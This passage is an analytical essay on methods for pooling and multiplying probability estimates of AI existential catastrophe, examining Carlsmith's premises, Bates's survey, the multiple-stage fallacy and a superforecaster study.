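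Each reviewer first updates alone, dividing their product by their answer to premise 1. Kokotajlo's product rises from 43.5% to 56.6%, and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2.1%. The group then averages the nine new products with equal weights, which gives 16.0%.

The 18.1% is the group's pooled probability for the conclusion, 11.2%, divided by its pooled probability for the first premise, 61.9%. Averaging the nine updated products with weights proportional to the answers to premise 1 gives the same result. The anonymous engineer, whose answer to premise 1 was 90%, now has 16% of the weight instead of an equal share of 11%. Garfinkel's weight falls to 5.4% and Aschenbrenner's to 4.5%. Thorstad's rises to 13.5%, because he gave premise 1 a probability of 75% and his very low answers were to later premises.

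The last two figures differ because linear pooling and updating do not commute, so the order in which the group does them affects the result. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, trace the requirement that the order shouldn't matter, called external Bayesianity, to a 1964 paper by Madansky. When people update separately, each learns what the evidence implies about the remaining steps, but a group that updates its pooled view also learns something about which of its members to trust. For the reviewers, this additional effect adds 2.1 points.

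Leitgeb describes this as a dilemma because there seem to be equally good reasons for either order. The group can avoid it by reweighting the reviewers by their answers to premise 1 after each reviewer updates separately. Both orders then give 18.1%.

The group should do this if its weights expressed how likely each reviewer was to be right, since a good or bad prediction is evidence of that. But a committee may give its members equal weight because each represents a different organisation, and a poor forecast is then no reason to reduce a member's weight. Such a committee could report 16.0% without inconsistency.

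A group could also replace linear pooling with logarithmic pooling, applied to the seven ways the chain can end. When premise 1 comes true, the reviewers' figure then rises from 1.75% to 3.4%, whether they update before or after pooling. Each reviewer updates by ruling out the ending in which the chain breaks at the first step and scaling up the probabilities of the other six by a common factor. The pool's final scaling cancels these factors, which is why the order doesn't matter. However, the reviewers' success in predicting premise 1 has no effect on their influence, and the result remains very sensitive to Thorstad's very low estimates.

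Leitgeb proposes keeping linear pooling and the original weights but updating by imaging instead of the usual method. Under the usual method, a person rules out every possibility that conflicts with the evidence and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Under imaging, the probability of each excluded possibility moves to the remaining possibilities most like it, in shares that are the same for everybody. Leitgeb draws on Gärdenfors's 1982 theorem that only methods of this form always commute with linear pooling, meaning that the result is the same whether people update before or after pooling.

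The reviewers' average probability that premise 1 is false was 38.1%, and imaging would have to divide this between catastrophe and safety. If a tenth of it went to catastrophe, the new figure would be 11.2% + 3.8%, or 15.0%. If three-tenths did, it would be 22.6%. So the group would first have to agree on how dangerous APS systems would be in the worlds where the reviewers had expected none, but they disagree about how dangerous such systems are.

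Leitgeb suggests using imaging when the evidence shows that the world has changed, and the usual method when we learn more about a world that stays the same. The usual method seems more natural for a forecast with a deadline, because the reviewers were uncertain which future would occur, and the arrival of APS systems rules out some of those futures.

Even the 18.1% leaves out part of the evidence. The reviewers gave probabilities that premise 1 would come true by 2070, but in this case the group has learned that it came true by 2026. A reviewer who gave 90% for 2070 might not have expected it before 2050 and been almost as surprised as Aschenbrenner. The right weights would use each reviewer's probability for 2026, which the questionnaire didn't include.

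Kokotajlo's median date for such systems was 2030, so those weights would probably favour him strongly. Suppose he would have given 25% for 2026 and each of the other reviewers would have given 5%. His weight would be 38%, and the group's figure would rise to 28%. That is a large increase to base on one correct prediction about the pace of AI progress, especially if the reviewers' skill at predicting that pace is only weakly related to their skill at judging whether people can keep control.

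An early arrival might also change the reviewers' later answers. They estimated the remaining steps assuming that APS systems arrive at some point before 2070. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, and there will be more than 40 years left for the other steps to happen before the deadline. Changing the weights can't correct for this, so the group would have to ask its members again.

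## Whether correlated answers reflect error or insight

If a forecaster is right about one step, whether they deserve extra trust on the next depends on why people's answers are correlated across steps. *Dissolving AI Risk*, which Bates posted online in 2022 under the name Froolow, made this a practical dispute. The essay mixed different people's answers as if each person's answers were independent. It arrived at a risk of 1.6%, although almost everyone who supplied the answers thought the risk was higher.

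Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023) noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

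### The survey and the 5,000 synthetic estimates

Bates recruited 42 people through three websites whose readers are interested in AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's argument but took the invention of AGI for granted, which removed his first premise. They also dropped the 2070 deadline, and a new question distinguished AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Participants answered each question on the assumption that the answer to every earlier one was yes.

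| Step, in plain words | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks. | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets access to things that let it do a lot of damage. | 85.1% | 85.9% |
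| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe. | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

When the survey asked for the overall risk outright, the pooled answers were 23.2% for everyone and 39.1% for the experts.

These figures, which the essay's table calls averages, are geometric means of odds converted back to probabilities, not the arithmetic means most readers would expect. The formula doesn't work with odds of zero or infinity, so Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. An answer of 99.9% stayed as it was, so it counted as more confident than an answer of 100%.

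The next part of the method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. Scientists often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation lasts. Published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

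Sandberg and colleagues broke the published estimates into their seven factors. They picked one published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values to get a synthetic estimate, then repeated this many times. The synthetic estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% were below one, so an empty galaxy shouldn't be a great surprise given the astronomers' own numbers.

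Bates did the same with the survey, building 5,000 synthetic estimates from the answers to the six questions. About half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, the headline figure.

If all 42 people answer all six questions, there are about 5.5 billion ways to choose one answer to each, and only 42 of these take all six answers from the same person. The 5,000 draws are therefore very unlikely to include any respondent's full set of answers. Mixing the answers in this way removes the covariance between answers across people.

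### How much of the 1.6% comes from mixing

The discussion under the essay produced enough further figures to separate the effect of the mixing from that of the formula.

| What is pooled | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each question, then multiplied | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| The 5,000 synthetic estimates | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Respondents' own products | 17.3% | 2.3% |

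The first two figures in the middle column agree because the mean of the synthetic estimates always equals the premise-based figure, apart from sampling error. After a commenter pointed this out, Bates confirmed that the six arithmetic means multiply to 9.74%, while the 5,000 draws average 9.65%. The simulation is needed for the shape of the distribution, but its mean can be calculated directly.

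Bates attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty into account. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, but the 18.7% pools the answers to each question before multiplying, while the 1.6% pools the whole products. With this formula, pooling by question never gives a lower figure than pooling products, and for Carlsmith's nine reviewers, switching from questions to products lowered the estimate from 4.6% to 1.35%. A large fall was therefore likely whether or not anyone mixed the answers. Without mixing, the figure would have been 2.3% instead of 1.6%.

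Measuring the effect of mixing requires comparing arithmetic means. Respondents' own products average 17.3% and the synthetic estimates average 9.6%, so mixing lowered the mean by 7.7 percentage points, or a little under half. Respondents who skipped questions may account for some of the gap, and the rest comes from the covariance of answers across people. The ratio of the two means, 1.8, is close to the 2.0 for Carlsmith's reviewers, a separate and much smaller group.

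The geometric figures can't show this effect properly, because covariance doesn't change a geometric mean of probabilities. The gap between 2.3% and 1.6% comes from the conversion to odds, the missing answers and the approximations in the simulation.

The choice of formula therefore contributed much more to the headline figure than the mixing did. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the synthetic figure by six. The low figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When another commenter asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

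### A skewed distribution and a low estimate

The essay claims that the distribution of risk is skewed, with many low values balanced by a few very high ones. It also makes a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that 1.6% is the best estimate of the risk.

The skew is real, since one low answer pulls a product down much further than a high answer can lift it. But mixing isn't needed to produce it, because the respondents' own products are also very skewed, with an arithmetic mean of 17.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%.

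The low estimate doesn't follow from the skew, and a toy example in the Fermi paper helps show why. Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. Allowing for the uncertainty in each factor raises that chance to 21%.

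Yet the average probability per star is one in a billion in both calculations. The uncertainty instead changed the probability that there are any civilisations at all. That probability depends on the whole distribution because it can't exceed 100%, so a galaxy with an expected million civilisations can't offset one with an expected 0.001.

AI catastrophe concerns only one planet, and the chain of estimates already ends in the probability of that catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 25%, and the same rule applies however skewed the distribution is.

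A commenter who worked at the foundation behind the prize made the same point with a bet on two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but nobody knows which. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. Pooling the two chances by the geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down.

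Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling forecasts, but held this view weakly and cared more about the distribution than about any single figure. An example from the same discussion shows how the distribution can matter. Houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of fire each year, but those wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and the rest 1%. It would be well worth finding out who wired your house before deciding whether to move, but until you know, 10% is the right figure for pricing insurance.

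A survey also seems unlikely to supply such a distribution. One respondent may answer 50% because the outcome seems to depend on luck. Another may think the risk is either 1% or 99% and be unable to tell which. Both answer 50%, but only the second believes that research could reveal whether we live in a safe world. The spread of the synthetic estimates shows how much people disagree, but the essay treats it as a spread of possible worlds.

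### Mood or worldview

Settling on the arithmetic mean still leaves a choice between two figures from the survey, 9.6% and 17.3%. The argument for the mixed figure has four parts.

1. A person's answers to different steps tend to be high together or low together.
2. This happens because some people are gloomier than others, and their gloom has nothing to do with evidence about AI.
3. Averaging the answers to each step cancels the gloomy errors against the cheerful ones.
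4. The product of the averages is therefore closer to the truth than the average of the products.

The survey's figures support the first part, and the dispute is over the second. A commenter on the essay said that scrambling people's answers makes sense if the correlation mainly reflects errors in reasoning, but not if it reflects the structure of the situation.

Suppose half of a large panel gives each of six steps a probability of 80% and the other half gives each step 40%. The average for each step is 60%, so premise-based pooling gives 0.6^6, or 4.7%. Multiplying each member's own estimates gives 26.2% for the first half and 0.4% for the second. Conclusion-based pooling averages these products and gives 13.3%.

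In one version of the story, all members have seen the same evidence, and it supports 60% for each of the six steps. Half of them are gloomy by temperament and add 20 points to every step, while the other half are cheerful and subtract 20. The correct final probability is 4.7%. Premise-based pooling gives exactly this figure because the errors cancel at each step. Conclusion-based pooling gives a figure nearly three times too high, because each member's errors compound when the steps are multiplied, and the gloomy members end up much further above 4.7% than the cheerful members end up below it.

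In another version, the members' answers depend on which of two accounts of AI development they accept, rather than on their moods. The evidence so far supports the accounts equally. If AI improves in sudden jumps, every step has a probability of 80%. If it improves slowly enough for people to learn from small failures, every step has a probability of 40%. Half the panel has adopted each account, and every member reasons from it correctly. The correct probability is then 13.3%, which is what conclusion-based pooling gives. Premise-based pooling gives 4.7% because it in effect averages over all 64 ways to assign one of the two accounts to each of the six steps. Of these, 62 combine sudden jumps at some steps with slow improvement at others, a view that nobody on the panel holds and that may not be coherent.

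Real panels probably have some of both. Suppose one account gives every step 70% and the other gives every step 50%, and each member adds or subtracts 10 points depending on mood, with moods split evenly within each camp. The answers are then 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% in equal numbers.

| Why the answers move together | Correct probability | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood only | 4.7% | 4.7% | 13.3% |
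| Worldview only | 13.3% | 4.7% | 13.3% |
| Both | 6.7% | 4.7% | 9.0% |

The first two rows describe identical sets of answers, so no statistic calculated from them can show which procedure is right. Someone who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should report the midpoint, 9.0%. For Bates's survey, the midpoint is about 13.5%. The midpoint is a compromise, but it is easier to defend than either extreme when nobody knows why the answers are correlated.

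Even if mood fully explains the correlation between answers, averaging removes its effect only if gloomy and cheerful members balance out. With three gloomy members for every cheerful one, premise-based pooling gives 11.8% and conclusion-based pooling gives 19.8%, though the correct figure is still 4.7%. This matters for a survey of people who chose to answer questions about AI catastrophe on websites where many readers already worry about it. Premise-based pooling can reduce an error that most of the panel shares, but can't remove it.

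The Drake equation is a better case for mixing than AI risk is. Sandberg and colleagues note that its results seem to depend heavily on whether the author is an optimist or a pessimist. Its factors also belong to separate subjects. It is hard to think of a discovery that would justify raising both the share of planets where life begins and the lifetime of a civilisation, so an author who puts both high may simply want other civilisations to exist.

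The steps towards an AI catastrophe share causes. The difficulty of building aligned systems and the difficulty of stopping a misaligned one both depend on how fast AI improves and how carefully its developers work. Asking about each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened links the answers further. *What are the odds?* (2025) contrasts pandemic measures, where closing a border doesn't affect how often people wash their hands, with a recent model of AI risk in which each layer of safety matters only after the earlier ones have failed. To judge a later layer, a respondent has to imagine why the earlier ones failed. If they failed because the AI was far more capable than anyone expected, the later layer is more likely to fail too.

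A person's answers can also depend on each other because of how that person reads the questions. Bates found that respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant. A strict reader, who counts almost any unwanted behaviour as misalignment, might say that aligned systems are 90% likely to be harder to build, but that only 20% of such cases would end in humanity losing control. A loose reader, who counts only dangerous behaviour, might say 30% and 60%. Each reader's answers multiply to 18%. Averaging each answer first gives 60% and 40%, which multiply to 24%, because this partly combines the strict reader's broad definition with the loose reader's high chance of disaster. The error here is upwards, so averaging the answers separately doesn't always make the risk look lower.

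### Bates's replies

Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to the method, and the essay calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The defence was that the correlations were too small to change the conclusion.

In support, Bates published a table of the correlations between the six answers and marked the statistically significant ones. More correlations were significant than chance would produce, but most of these involved the question about alignment. Positive correlations outnumbered negative ones, which Bates took as some evidence of a general tendency to optimism or pessimism.

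Counting significant correlations is a poor test here. With 42 respondents, a correlation must be about 0.30 to pass the usual significance threshold. If the true correlation between every pair of answers were 0.25, each would have only about a one-in-three chance of passing, so most would probably be missed. Yet under the lognormal formula, correlations of that size across six steps can make the average of respondents' own products 2.6 times the product of the averages. The effect on the conclusion depends on the sum of all the covariances, and comparing 17.3% with 9.6% measures that sum directly.

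Bates also tested a truncated model, which reduced the six steps to four by merging those that seemed hardest to separate, such as humanity's loss of control and the judgement that this would be a catastrophe. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Bates concluded that correlation between a few steps didn't matter much.

The stable geometric mean is weak evidence for this. Merging two steps means multiplying each person's two answers before the draw. With complete data, this leaves the geometric mean of the probabilities unchanged, however strongly the answers are correlated. The arithmetic mean would have been more informative. Each merger keeps the covariance between the merged steps, while the draw removes the covariance between steps that stay separate. As more steps are merged, the arithmetic mean would therefore move from the mixed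 result towards the average of each person's own product, and would reach it once all six steps were merged.

In the last reply, Bates estimated that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, and argued that this is tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is fair if the aim is to show that estimates of AI risk are very rough. It is less convincing for a contest in which the fund had named figures, such as 3% and 7%, that would change its plans, because a factor of two can easily move an estimate past one of them.

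### Data that could separate the two explanations

A survey that asks each person each question once can't separate the effects of mood and worldview. The simplest way to separate them is to ask the questions on different days, because moods change quickly and a person's general account of AI should last for months. The effect of mood may be large, since Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

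Suppose the members of the panel with both moods and worldviews answer one question a day for six days, and a new coin toss decides each person's mood every morning. Someone whose account supports 70% will say 80% on some days and 60% on others, and the average product of that person's six answers is 0.7^6, or 11.8%. For someone whose account supports 50%, it is 1.6%. The average over the panel is 6.7%, which is correct. The procedure also gives the right answer for the other two panels in the table, because it averages out the moods while still multiplying answers based on the same person's account. In practice, people would remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, so the questions would need to be weeks apart.

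Repeated questions won't detect a lifelong gloomy temperament, so the survey could also include questions with no plausible connection to AI, such as the chance of a large volcanic eruption or a deep recession. If the people who give high answers about AI also give high answers about volcanoes, temperament probably explains part of the correlation. The existing questions offer a weaker version of this test. Whether losing control would be a catastrophe is mostly a question of values, so there is little reason for the answers to correlate with people's views on how hard alignment is. A strong correlation would suggest that mood affects both.

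The survey could also test whether the answers within a worldview are correlated because they depend on a shared cause, such as sudden jumps in AI ability. Respondents would first estimate how likely such jumps are, then answer the six questions twice, once assuming that the jumps happen and once assuming that they don't. If the worldview explanation is correct and the survey has named the right cause, the optimists and pessimists should give similar answers under each assumption, and most of the correlation should disappear. If the pessimists' answers stay 40 points higher under both assumptions, either the two groups disagree about something else or the correlation reflects mood.

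Bates's figures offer slight evidence that the experts' greater worry reflected more than general pessimism. The experts were more worried than the group as a whole, but mostly about one step, the growth of AI's power until humanity loses control, where they gave 75.9% against 57.0%. They gave a slightly lower estimate for the incentives to build AGI, whereas general pessimism would have raised all their answers. But this compares only the two groups' averages, and differences within each group could still be due to mood.

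The most direct test would be to collect a few hundred short chains of events that settle within a year or two, ask a panel about every step, and count how often whole chains come true. With 200 chains like the ones above, the mood explanation predicts that about nine will come true in full. The worldview explanation predicts about 27 if a different disagreement lies behind each chain. If one disagreement lies behind all of them, it predicts either about one or about 52, depending on which half of the panel is right. The chains would need to resemble the AI argument in length and in how much their steps have in common, and mood may affect people's answers about next year's events less than their answers about the end of human control.

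## When a direct estimate differs from the product of the premises

Carlsmith's nine reviewers gave overall probabilities as well as premise probabilities. Pooling their probabilities for each premise and multiplying the results gives 5.6%, averaging the products of each reviewer's own premise probabilities gives 11.2%, and averaging their overall probabilities gives 13.6%.

The gap between 5.6% and 11.2% comes from covariance across reviewers, and it would exist even if every reviewer were coherent. The gap between 11.2% and 13.6% exists because some reviewers gave an overall figure that their own premises don't imply, which could happen even on a panel with only one member.

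Using direct estimates instead of products raises the mean by 2.4 points here, almost entirely because of one person. Kokotajlo's product is 43.5%, but his direct estimate is 65%. Without him, the mean would rise only from 7.1% to 7.2%. The median is 3.5% either way.

The questionnaire asked for the probability of catastrophe in scenarios where all six premises are true, which is the same probability the product gives, so Kokotajlo's two figures can't both be right. In Carlsmith's collection, *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo commented that his real view was more pessimistic than his product, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. For the product to match his direct estimate of 65% while he kept his 77% for the first premise, his answers for the other five would have to average about 97%, rather than the 89% they do.

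The other eight overall figures are each within a percentage point of that reviewer's product, probably because most of the reviewers multiplied. Garfinkel listed 0.4%, which is his product, but wrote afterwards that he was surprised it was so small and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. An overall figure may therefore not be a separate estimate, and a panel that wants direct estimates has to ask for them before anyone multiplies. Bates's survey asked for direct estimates. Pooled by the geometric mean of odds, they came to ten times the pooled products of respondents' own step estimates, though some of that gap may come from catastrophes outside the six steps.

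### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the alleged fallacy while discussing a forecast about the 2016 US election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. After Trump had passed the first four, the two remaining stages at 50% each implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

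Trump's success is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The comparison between 25% and 74% is more useful because it concerns the later stages after the earlier ones had happened, which is what a conditional probability is meant to describe. But the markets had months of news that Silver lacked, which may explain some of the difference.

Yudkowsky blames three habits: failing to condition on the earlier steps, avoiding extreme probabilities, and overlooking routes to the conclusion that bypass a step. They should be treated separately because they have different remedies and one of them can raise the answer as well as lower it.

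People can fail to condition even when they know that they should. Suppose someone is evenly split between the sudden-jump account of AI development, under which each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening, and the slow-improvement account, under which each has a 40% chance. They should give the first step 60%. Each step that happens makes the sudden-jump account more credible, so they should give the other five 67%, 72%, 76%, 78% and 79%, for a product of 13.3%. If they consider each step afresh, they will say 60% six times and get 4.7%.

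These figures are the same as the divided panel's, but here the disagreement is within one person's mind, so averaging each person's own product doesn't help. A panel of such people would get 4.7% by either procedure, with no covariance to reveal the error. Yudkowsky adds that people who understand the rule still tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than being surprised.

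A more recent dispute was about whether calling the probabilities "conditional" is enough to avoid the fallacy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog broke the path to AI catastrophe into five stages, with probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He anticipated the objection and replied that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages, and that he thought the later ones were still uncertain, unlike the later stages of Trump's campaign. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that intending to condition doesn't guarantee doing it. He objected in particular to the blogger's taking an "outside view" of each step, because someone who has already imagined several specific things going wrong can no longer rely on a general-purpose figure for the next one.

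The second habit, avoiding extreme probabilities, can also have a large effect. If each of six steps has a conditional probability of 95%, the conclusion has a probability of 74%. A cautious person who assigns 85% to each step gets 38%. This caution can seem like a virtue, especially to people who have read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky points out that assigning 90% to one of Trump's last two stages and 80% to the other would have sounded rash, but the market price implied roughly those probabilities.

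But a pull towards the middle lowers the product only when the true probabilities are high. If each of six steps has a true probability of 10% and people say 20%, the product is 64 times too high. Harms gives an example in which the steps lead to safety. Humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows little about any given year puts the chance of survival at 99% for each. This implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. Whether the habit makes catastrophe look too likely or too unlikely therefore depends on the true probabilities of the steps and on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety.

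Bypassing a step is a different matter, because the product may be a correct answer to a narrower question. For any list of steps,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with all the steps) + P(catastrophe without all the steps).

A list of premises is an incomplete decomposition if the last term is more than negligible. Carlsmith put that term at one or two percentage points. Lifland's product was 30%, but he put catastrophe from AI by any route at about 35% to 40%. Bentham's Bulldog gave the five-stage path 2.6% and people's misuse of AI a separate 8%, so the 2.6% is not his whole estimate of AI risk. None of these people was inconsistent.

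Listing every route can inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that someone who adds up the probabilities of many routes, each slightly overestimated, can make almost anything look likely. Adding also counts overlaps more than once. Three independent routes at 40% each add up to 120%, but the chance that at least one happens is 78%. People seldom do the sum, and the post suggests that the overestimate is more often implicit in a remark that the case for something is "disjunctive".

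Some people doubt that the fallacy deserves its name. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes to success because they seemed much less likely, and that he would like to see whether the approach had been useful in other cases before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there often broke questions into stages. The chain rule is valid, but people disagree about whether forecasters can supply the conditional probabilities it requires.

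### Soares, Lifland and Carlsmith

Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, made this charge against Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will arrive at a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

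Soares assigned probabilities to the premises in both versions of the argument. In the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He expected the six-premise version to produce a lower number, and it did. He gave those premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 69%. He thought even 77% was too low.

Carlsmith's own numbers fit less well with the charge that the number of steps drove his answer. If it had, halving the number of steps should have raised the product considerably, but both his versions gave about 5%. This is only moderate evidence in his favour, because he knew the first answer when he chose the probabilities for the second. It does suggest that his views on AI were consistent across the two lists.

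Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He was considering a higher probability for premise 5, because a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where it can do far worse. But he rejected a general rule against long arguments, because some claims require many things to happen. His example is the prediction that on the next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying probabilities is appropriate there. In his view, the skill lies in dividing an argument into exactly as many steps as the claim requires. A single overall estimate, with no steps at all, can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

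If some underlying factor makes several steps likely together, Carlsmith would turn that factor into a premise. For Trump, the factor might be that he was a very effective campaigner. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of that factor, and of each stage with and without it. Carlsmith found it harder to name such a factor for AI. The difficulty of alignment and the date of advanced AI seem largely unrelated in the world itself. The best link he could find was about whom to believe, since if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one, he would probably be right about the other.

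That is a reason to raise the later probabilities. Soares similarly wrote that if the future passes neatly through the first stages someone named in advance, the process that picked those stages was probably somewhat reliable. The size of the increase should depend on how well success on one step predicts success on the next, as it does when a panel reweights its members.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith described catastrophe as a chain of conditions that must all hold, and survival as the failure of any one of them. He wanted survival described as a chain too. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious style of answering therefore gives a 77.5% chance of disaster when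 the chain describes survival.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but questioned whether humanity "needs" all three conditions to survive. There is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a research culture that isn't very competent. A list of conditions for survival can therefore miss bypass routes, just as a list of conditions for catastrophe can. Suppose that meeting all three conditions, which has a 22.5% chance, guaranteed survival, and that humanity had a 30% chance of surviving otherwise. The total chance of survival would then be 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%. A chain for survival is a fair check on a chain for catastrophe only if both lists are close to complete.

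Lifland, an experienced forecaster, raised a related worry that a reader judging whether AI will disempower humanity is likely to picture one system or one developer. Lasting safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that takes over. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding this, the chance that all of them did would be only 36%. A reader who pictured one developer would put the risk at 5% instead of 64%. Lifland thought people should start by asking how likely the world is to reach a "win condition", a board-game term for a position from which victory is fairly secure.

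Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems is important, and that his report could have stressed this more. But he didn't want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, since that would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe has to know which situations are stable. Lifland seems right on this point. His objection only requires respondents to interpret the existing steps as covering every developer up to the deadline.

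### The Good Judgment study

The largest set of outside answers to Carlsmith's six questions comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom counted as AI experts, each answered the questions on their own.

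Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their own figures. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | First-round median | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
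| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters ended up more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the other three. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that the overall figure was only a third of the product of the medians in the first round but about five times the product in the final round, as critics of multiplying would predict. Between the two rounds, the product fell by three-quarters while the overall figure roughly tripled. Discussion may have caused this, but so may the forecasters who joined after the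 first round.

In the first round, 18 of the 21 forecasters estimated every premise and also gave a direct estimate of the overall risk. The direct estimate matched the product of the forecaster's premise estimates, allowing for rounding, in 13 cases and differed in the other five.

| First round, 18 forecasters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Premises pooled, then multiplied | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Own products | 1.6% | 0.2% |
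| Overall figures | 2.6% | 0.25% |

With the median, nearly all of the difference is between the product of the pooled premises and the pooled products of each forecaster's own premises. Most forecasters, like Carlsmith's reviewers, gave at least one very low answer, which makes their own product small but doesn't show up in the premise medians. With the mean, covariance between the premise estimates adds half a percentage point, and differences between forecasters' products and their overall figures add another point.

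Two forecasters account for that percentage point, and the other differences roughly cancel out. One answered 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5% and 6%, which multiply to 0.007%, but gave an overall figure of 5%. The other had a product of 0.4% and an overall figure of 15%. Each forecaster's overall figure equals their answer to premise 5. They may have given unconditional answers to the later questions, which would make the products count their earlier doubts several times. If so, their overall figures are much closer than the products to what they believe.

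Low answers to premise 6, which assumes the loss of power, raise the same suspicion. One superforecaster answered 0.1%. This forecaster may have concluded that people would flourish under AI rule, or may have estimated the probability of the whole scenario instead. Carlsmith noted that one of his earlier reviewers, the anonymous computer scientist, may have made the same kind of mistake.

The direct estimate was not always higher than the product. One forecaster's answers multiply to 16%, but their direct estimate was 12%. A correction that raised every product would have moved this one further from the direct estimate.

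The final medians can't show how much of the fivefold gap comes from incoherent individuals, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products even when everyone is coherent. But a single person who held all these estimates would be incoherent. The first five medians multiply to a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, while the overall estimate is a 1% chance that AI does this and that it is a catastrophe. Disempowerment that is a catastrophe would then be twice as likely as disempowerment of any kind. One funder could use the 0.2% and another the 1%, and both could say they were relying on the superforecasters.

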